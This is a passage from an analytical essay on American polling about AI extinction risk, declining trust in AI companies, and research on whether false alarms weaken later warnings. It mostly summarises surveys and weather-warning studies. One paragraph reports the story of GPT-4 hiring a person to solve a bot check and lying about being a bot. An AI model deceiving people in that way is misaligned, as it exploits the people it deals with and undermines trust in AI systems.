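Some of the gap between 73% and 27% may be due to the events of the summer and September, but the wording probably explains most of it. "Concerned" can mean several things. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may be very concerned because so much is at stake. Others may think the question is how bad extinction would be, and few would call that minor. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end".

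Such questions seem to partly measure general unease. In March, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI when asked a question that did not mention survival. In September, the same share were very concerned about human survival. YouGov did not name AI in the survey that produced the 41% in the table, but the result is close to what it found in 2023, when it did name AI.

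Asking "how likely" removes some of this ambiguity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine. It found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Most of them, 25% of all voters, did not list AI among their two most important issues, leaving only about 2% who did. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who listed it.

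Voters could choose only two issues and may have picked problems that were already costing them money, so "don't care" is a harsh reading. But people who truly expected AI to kill everyone would surely be more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. Many who say they expect this probably don't believe it firmly enough for it to affect anything else, or they expect the danger to arrive long after the next election.

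Answers to policy questions depend just as much on the alternatives pollsters offer. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, tried several versions of its questions on 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% supported a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Support for the ban fell to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore both cite accurate figures from the same poll to support their case.

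The institute got its highest figures by asking voters to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to attract agreement. In one case, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addressed it, but voters who accepted only one of those claims had no way to say so. When voters had to choose between oversight and a lighter approach, between 62% and 78% chose oversight. The wording changed the size of the majority, but support for any kind of oversight never fell below 59%, the figure for national-security testing of the most capable models. Party made little difference to support for oversight, even though it had come to matter so much for fear of AI. Among Democrats, 88% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, as did 83% of Republicans.

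### Trust in the people in charge

Between 2025 and 2026, belief in the danger grew while trust in the people developing AI fell. The repeated questions on trust cover fewer years than those on concern:

| Question | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 27% |
| People who do not represent my interests are leading AI development (Quinnipiac) | 37%, April 2025 | 47%, March |
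| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI (Quinnipiac) | 73%, April 2025 | 76%, March |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | 62%, 2024 | 67%, February |

Gallup's figure fell by only four points and was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024, so the extinction warnings of 2023 did not start a steady decline in trust. The fall was much steeper among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But Gallup asks about businesses in general, so the drop could reflect irritation with a bank's chatbot as easily as distrust of an AI company such as Anthropic.

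Quinnipiac's question about the people leading AI development comes closer to measuring trust in the companies that issue warnings. The share of Americans who thought these people represented their interests stayed at 5%, while the share who said they did not know enough to judge fell from 54% to 46%. The growth in distrust came mostly from people who had previously been undecided.

About six in ten Americans told Pew they were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Democrats and Republicans barely differed on this in 2024, but by 2026 the share who were not confident was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

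Few people want AI companies to make the big decisions about AI. Anthropic's survey of about 52,000 Americans found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI develops. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so it is unlikely to have skewed the result in this direction. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter, Americans ranked companies fourth among the bodies that should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. In an AI Policy Institute poll, likely voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

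This shows a preference for the government over the companies, but little trust in either. In May, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Distrust of the companies is therefore part of a wider distrust of the people in charge of AI, including officials who never warned about extinction.

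### Sincere or promotional?

Critics have accused AI companies of using warnings as publicity since GPT-2, but no pollster appears to have asked Americans whether they think the warnings are sincere.

In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Of those surveyed, 78% thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and 78% thought they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% thought they wanted to advance science and medicine, and 68% thought they wanted to make tasks easier. Since 78 and 71 add up to 149, at least 49% must have thought the companies wanted both power and scientific progress. Many Americans evidently believe that AI companies have both selfish and decent motives. They might judge the companies' warnings about AI the same way, but CBS asked only about motives for promoting it.

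In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey that ended five days before the Mythos announcement, 38% of Americans said they felt sceptical about advances in AI. This answer is harder to interpret, because they might have doubted that AI was as powerful as its makers claimed, or that it would do them any good. Only the first doubt would make someone dismiss a warning.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, many people distrusted the leaders of AI companies but still feared what the companies are building. Only 24% of Americans trusted the leaders, 3% "a lot" and 21% "some", while 74% had little or no trust in them. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful. Senator Josh Hawley held much the same view in 2023.

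The polls don't show whether these people believe the companies' warnings. They may have come to fear AI through professors, films or their own dislike of the technology, without giving the warnings any credit. Or they may believe a distrusted company when it says something that makes its own product look bad.

Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, told people that they should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This was a test of campaign messages, not a national poll, but the split matches YouGov's finding that fear of extinction had grown only among liberals. The test also suggested that a warning can fail to persuade people without reducing their support for regulation much. People backed all six policies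 Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

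## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Polls can show that Americans stayed worried about AI after several apparent false alarms, but not how worried they would have been without those alarms. Storm researchers can come closer to measuring the effect of false alarms, because storm warnings are common and people soon know whether the storm came. These researchers look for a "false-alarm effect" or "cry-wolf effect", in which people trust warnings less, or respond to them less, after earlier false alarms.

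### Two hurricanes that missed

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina twice ordered people to leave the coast, first for Hurricane Bertha and then for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had interviewers question 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops.

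*Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reported that 42% of residents had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. The increase does not rule out a false-alarm effect, because Fran was the stronger storm and even more people might have left if Bertha had not missed. The reasons people gave are better evidence. When interviewers asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, about a third said yes, 48% said it would depend and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no blamed the false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had stayed for both storms, so they had not lost patience after leaving unnecessarily.

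In the survey, between 15 and 18% of residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, while 6 to 8% named the governor's office. Among those who said what their next decision would depend on, fewer than 2% named official orders. Dow concluded that officials had lost credibility, but nobody had asked these questions before Bertha, so residents may always have preferred the Weather Channel. Residents could take a hurricane seriously without relying on the governor, much as many Americans now fear AI without trusting the people who run AI companies.

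### Tornadoes and the places with the most false alarms

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter used this variation to test whether false alarms increase casualties. They compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences between the storms and the places they hit. Where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher.

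That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard a warning. Places with many false alarms might be more dangerous for some reason the analysis left out. The two economists also found that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm. Forecasters who issue fewer warnings will raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes, so they could not expect that change alone to save lives. Forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and Simmons saw merit in the change.

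Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a real tornado warning about what they had done in response. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. When that share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower, assuming the researchers entered the shares as percentages, as the size of the result suggests. Residents had little idea how often the warnings failed. Asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area on a ten-point scale, about 65% chose one or two. These impressions did not predict what they did.

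It is hard to see how people could lose faith in warnings because of failures they had not noticed. They may have learned to wait without being able to explain why, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged caution, and a larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect* (2019), did not find the same thing. Its survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they took shelter or other precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely notice more failed warnings and are also quicker to take cover.

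But Lim and colleagues had few places with reliable warnings to compare with places where warnings were unreliable. The average false alarm ratio in their participants' counties was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived where every tornado warning in five years had been false. If people stop listening once most warnings prove false, a survey of such places would not detect the change.

### Salting the roads

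In a laboratory, researchers can choose the number of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked 354 students to play the manager of a road-maintenance company. Each night the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. By the cost-loss rule, salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

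Most students also got advice from a computer program. The researchers varied how cautious the program was, so some groups saw many more false alarms than others. The experiment covered 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing.

| Program advised salting when the chance of freezing was at least | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
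| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

(A compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice made no difference to what students did.)

Students trusted the most cautious program least and followed its advice less than that of the program set at 20%. LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first significant cry-wolf effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, though PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes their view that false alarms were a "subtle contributing factor". Cutting the false-alarm ratio from 64 to 60% did not significantly change trust or compliance. The experiment therefore found a false-alarm effect at the high end of the range but not in the middle, which explains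 why Lim and colleagues could list it as evidence against such an effect.

Students also trusted the program set at 40% about as much as the one set at 20%, although its advice was worse. It missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and a student who obeyed it exactly would have finished with nothing, compared with $15,000 for one who obeyed the program set at 20%. A forecaster who wants only to be trusted could therefore stay silent about many real dangers without losing much trust.

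Telling students the chance of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. When the program set at 20% also gave the probability, the compliance score rose from 1.11 to 1.20 and students made better decisions. Across all the programs, adding the probability raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74. When the road doesn't freeze, a forecast of "30%" looks less wrong than an instruction to salt it, and the probability let students decide for themselves how much risk to take.

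But in an earlier version of the game, where salting was worthwhile from about 17%, students who saw a probability between 17 and 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. Honestly stating a low probability can lead people to ignore a danger worth guarding against, which is a problem for anyone who thinks AI has a 5 or 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Why the weather studies disagree

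The studies measured different things. Dow asked about a single pair of storms, while a county can get false tornado warnings for years. People can follow a hurricane on television and see that it nearly hit them, but those who shelter from a tornado that never formed may never find out why they were warned. The consequences of acting on a warning also differ. Students spent imaginary money on a night's salt, while a family that leaves home for a hurricane can lose several days and have to pay for a hotel.

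The cause of a false alarm may also affect how people respond to it. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm", many distinguished between a reasonable warning that did not come true and one that should never have gone out. In Carnation, Washington, a dam siren has repeatedly sounded when there was no danger. One resident told the science magazine Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore." Forecasters who explain a near miss may keep more trust than operators whose siren keeps going off for no reason. *False Alarms and Near Misses* also recommends openness as a way to limit scepticism.

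The weather studies suggest that people are likely to take later warnings less seriously when false alarms are frequent and people have no good explanation for them. The studies do not support the idea that one or two failed warnings will make people stop listening.

### How far this applies to AI

The American weather service issues tornado warnings often, each one expires within hours, and the service has nothing to sell. Warnings about AI are rarer and vaguer, and many cannot be proved right or wrong for years. Some of the people who give them run companies that profit when AI is seen as powerful. Some of these differences could make people more likely to ignore later warnings after a false alarm about AI than after one about a tornado, and others could make them less likely.

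The false-alarm effect should be weaker when warnings are rare, since people have fewer failures to learn from. Suppose someone warns of ten unrelated dangers and correctly gives each a 5% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so ten false alarms would be the most likely result even for a perfect forecaster. If a rival gave each danger only a 0.5% chance, it would take about 50 warnings without a single disaster to shift the odds tenfold towards the rival. A county's weather office can build up a record that long, but nobody who warns about AI has one.

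Publicity could make people more likely to ignore later AI warnings. When an AI warning seems to fail, critics publicize it and can keep doing so for years, as they have with GPT-2, whereas most people do not notice when a tornado warning fails because nobody announces it. People can also attribute the failure of an AI warning to a commercial motive, an explanation they would hardly consider for a weather forecaster.

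People also have to decide whom to distrust after a warning fails. The weather service is a single organisation, but AI warnings have come from sources as separate as OpenAI, a Senate committee chairman and a professor who signed a statement about extinction. It would be unfair to distrust the professor because deepfakes did not disrupt the 2020 election, but people may do so if they think of all these warnings as coming from "the AI doomers".

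Nobody appears to have published an experiment that settles whether false alarms about AI make people ignore later warnings. Researchers could tell some people about a company's failed warning, tell others about one that came true, and then show everyone the same new warning. They would need to ask separately whether people believed the danger and whether they trusted the company, because people could lose trust in the company and still believe the danger. They would also need to decide what counts as a response. Someone warned that AI may escape human control can't take shelter, as they could from a tornado, and can do little except support a policy or vote.

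### The fear of looking foolish

False alarms can also discourage people from giving later warnings. In *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, and the money would be wasted if the virus never came. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. The researchers had assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so the difference probably came from participants' concern for their own reputations.

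Another study compared a 1% chance of a storm that would kill 100 million people with a 99% chance of one that would kill a million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but a person who warns of the first storm will nearly always seem to have been wrong. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when they had to warn of the unlikely storm.

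Caviola and colleagues also surveyed 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers imagined warning the public and the government about two AI risks, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate, that were equally important to prepare for. They worried more about being criticized for warning of the severe risk, with an average rating of 3.56 against 2.96 for the moderate one. This suggests that the public may hear too little from AI researchers about the gravest risks, whereas critics usually complain that it hears too much. But the survey measured worry about imagined warnings, so it did not show that any of the researchers had withheld a real one.

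Caviola and colleagues also tested whether people are blamed for false alarms, since the fear of blame doesn't show how much blame they receive. Legal experts, including judges, thought a decision to warn was less justified when the danger did not appear than when it did, even though the person giving the warning had known the same things in both cases. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and if trained judges show it, the fear of blame is reasonable.

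People who warned about AI seem to have faced mixed consequences. Critics have mocked OpenAI over GPT-2 for seven years, but Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, kept their audience. They are not typical researchers, however. Someone without a company behind them might lose a job or a grant, and news coverage doesn't show how many people were deterred from speaking.

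In the same studies, people were much more willing to give a warning if somebody else had already given it, which may be one reason open letters attract so many signatures. When a danger did not appear, people thought better of someone who had said in advance that it was unlikely but worth preparing for. Stating a probability also protected trust in the road-salting experiment.

Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously. These might bring out warnings that would otherwise go unheard, but they would make it harder to judge an expert's record or spot a financial interest, and both matter a great deal in AI. Institutions could instead regularly ask experts to estimate many risks, including unlikely ones. Experts answering a routine question have less reason to fear looking alarmist, and their answers would form a record that others could score.

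### What alarming messages do to people who hear them

A warning can have side effects before anyone knows whether it is false. Years of headlines about deepfakes, for example, might make viewers better at spotting fakes or lead them to doubt every video.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) ran two online experiments for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. People who had read a warning about deepfakes were no better at telling manipulated political videos from real ones, but they were more likely to think that whatever they watched was fake.

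In earlier experiments, politicians' denials of real scandals failed when voters could watch the scandal on video. If warnings teach voters to doubt videos in general, those denials could become more effective. This would increase the "liar's dividend", and people who warn about deepfakes could be helping the politicians they most want to expose. The experiments on warnings measured reactions soon after a message, so they cannot show whether the doubt lasts or changes anyone's vote. However, PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which media-literacy warnings had almost no effect. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the fake videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

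Warnings about disinformation in general can spread distrust in a similar way. The Berlin internet research institute HIIG summarises studies in which indiscriminate warnings lowered trust in the news media and made people doubt accurate information. In one of them, the political scientists Jungherr and Rauchfleisch gave some Americans an alarming account of the dangers of disinformation and others a balanced one. The alarming account made people see disinformation as a greater threat, more willing to support heavy restrictions on online speech, and less satisfied with how democracy was working. The balanced account made people less worried about disinformation. Neither account reduced support for democracy itself.

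The drop in satisfaction is the least certain of these results. Another American experiment found that messages about online misinformation lowered satisfaction with democracy, but a comparison of alarming, balanced and reassuring messages found no significant effect. The increased support for restrictions may matter more for AI policy. If an exaggerated warning can win support for a law, the people giving it have a reason to exaggerate, and voters may end up with restrictions they would not have chosen with better information.

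Stories about AI causing extinction do not seem to distract people from the harms AI is already causing, although critics had predicted they would. In three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry. People apparently do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But governments have limited time and money, and experiments on readers cannot show whether concern about extinction has led governments to set other subjects aside.

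All these experiments tested how people respond to a warning, not how they respond to learning that it was false. They show that a warning can change what people fear and whom they trust before anyone knows whether it was right, so a false alarm could do damage even if nobody ever noticed it was false.

### The charge of crying wolf

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world." Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the same panel, thought this was normal for a new technology and that people had once seen everything from trains to electricity as the end of the world.

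Guo's history is easy to dispute. Victorian doctors worried that train journeys could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after one killed a lineman in public, but neither fear was about the end of the world. A closer parallel is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. A man in Hawaii who feared this sued to stop the collider in 2008. Leading physicists agreed that the collider posed no danger, but AI researchers disagree about the risks of AI, and some of the most prominent are giving the warnings.

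Roose's charge is more serious, and critics can make it stronger than he did. They can argue that people who warn of doom without giving a date can never be proved wrong, yet ask others to make real sacrifices in the meantime. In 2023, for example, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed strict controls on models trained with more than 10²³ calculations. Developers who could not show that their models were "absolutely trustworthy" would have had to stop work on them or even withdraw them. Meta had already published a model above that threshold, Llama 2, and no catastrophe followed. A proposal is not a prediction, but people who have to act on either one bear the same burden.

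Critics can also point to warnings that left out important facts. One of the best-known stories about GPT-4 is that it hired a person online to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied about being a bot. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told it as an example of AI's power to manipulate people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) found that his version closely followed OpenAI's report on the model, which did not mention the human prompts and interventions that had helped GPT-4. A listener who later learns about this help has good reason to trust the next such story less, even though no forecast has failed. The boy in the fable lost his neighbours' trust because he lied, and a misleading anecdote is closer to a lie than an honest warning that does not come true.

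Defenders of the warnings build on this difference. They argue that people now use "crying wolf" for any alarm that ends well, and so discredit honest people for a single mistake. By the cost-loss rule, a grave enough danger can justify many false alarms. On this view, the public should judge forecasters over many predictions instead of ridiculing each one that fails.

This reply is right about honest warnings of unlikely events, but it assumes that the estimates are roughly correct. Someone who overstates every risk tenfold will also produce a long run of false alarms and say that they are to be expected. The public can tell accurate forecasters from those who exaggerate only if the forecasters give numbers and dates, which many people who warn about AI have not done.

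Defenders also say that critics rarely name a specific prediction of catastrophe that failed. Around the beginning of 2025, a writer who took the risk of extinction seriously asked on Twitter for examples and received none that she thought qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them presumably sympathetic, so the search was not very thorough. Counting only predictions of catastrophe also excluded GPT-2, because OpenAI had feared misuse, and would have excluded the claim that deepfakes would pollute the 2020 election. If warnings of lesser harms are counted, several have clearly been wrong.

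The defence holds up better for warnings about extinction, but partly because they were so hard to test. The same writer did offer a test, writing that it would be fair to say people like her had cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity had not appeared within ten years at most. Few others on her side have been as willing to say when they would accept that charge.

It is less clear whether people should raise the alarm about small harms to prepare for large ones. *Should we cry "wolf"?*, a short forum post, imagines shepherds who spot a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If they ignore it, they may get used to ignoring wolves as the wolves get bigger. If they shout, the villagers will expect a big wolf and feel deceived. A reader suggested shouting "let's prepare for real wolf" instead. OpenAI tried roughly that with GPT-2, but headlines still made the model sound like a major danger.

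Roose's separate claim that people were discounting the predictions has little support in the polls beyond a temporary dip in concern. The charge describes some of the people who gave warnings better than it describes the public's response.
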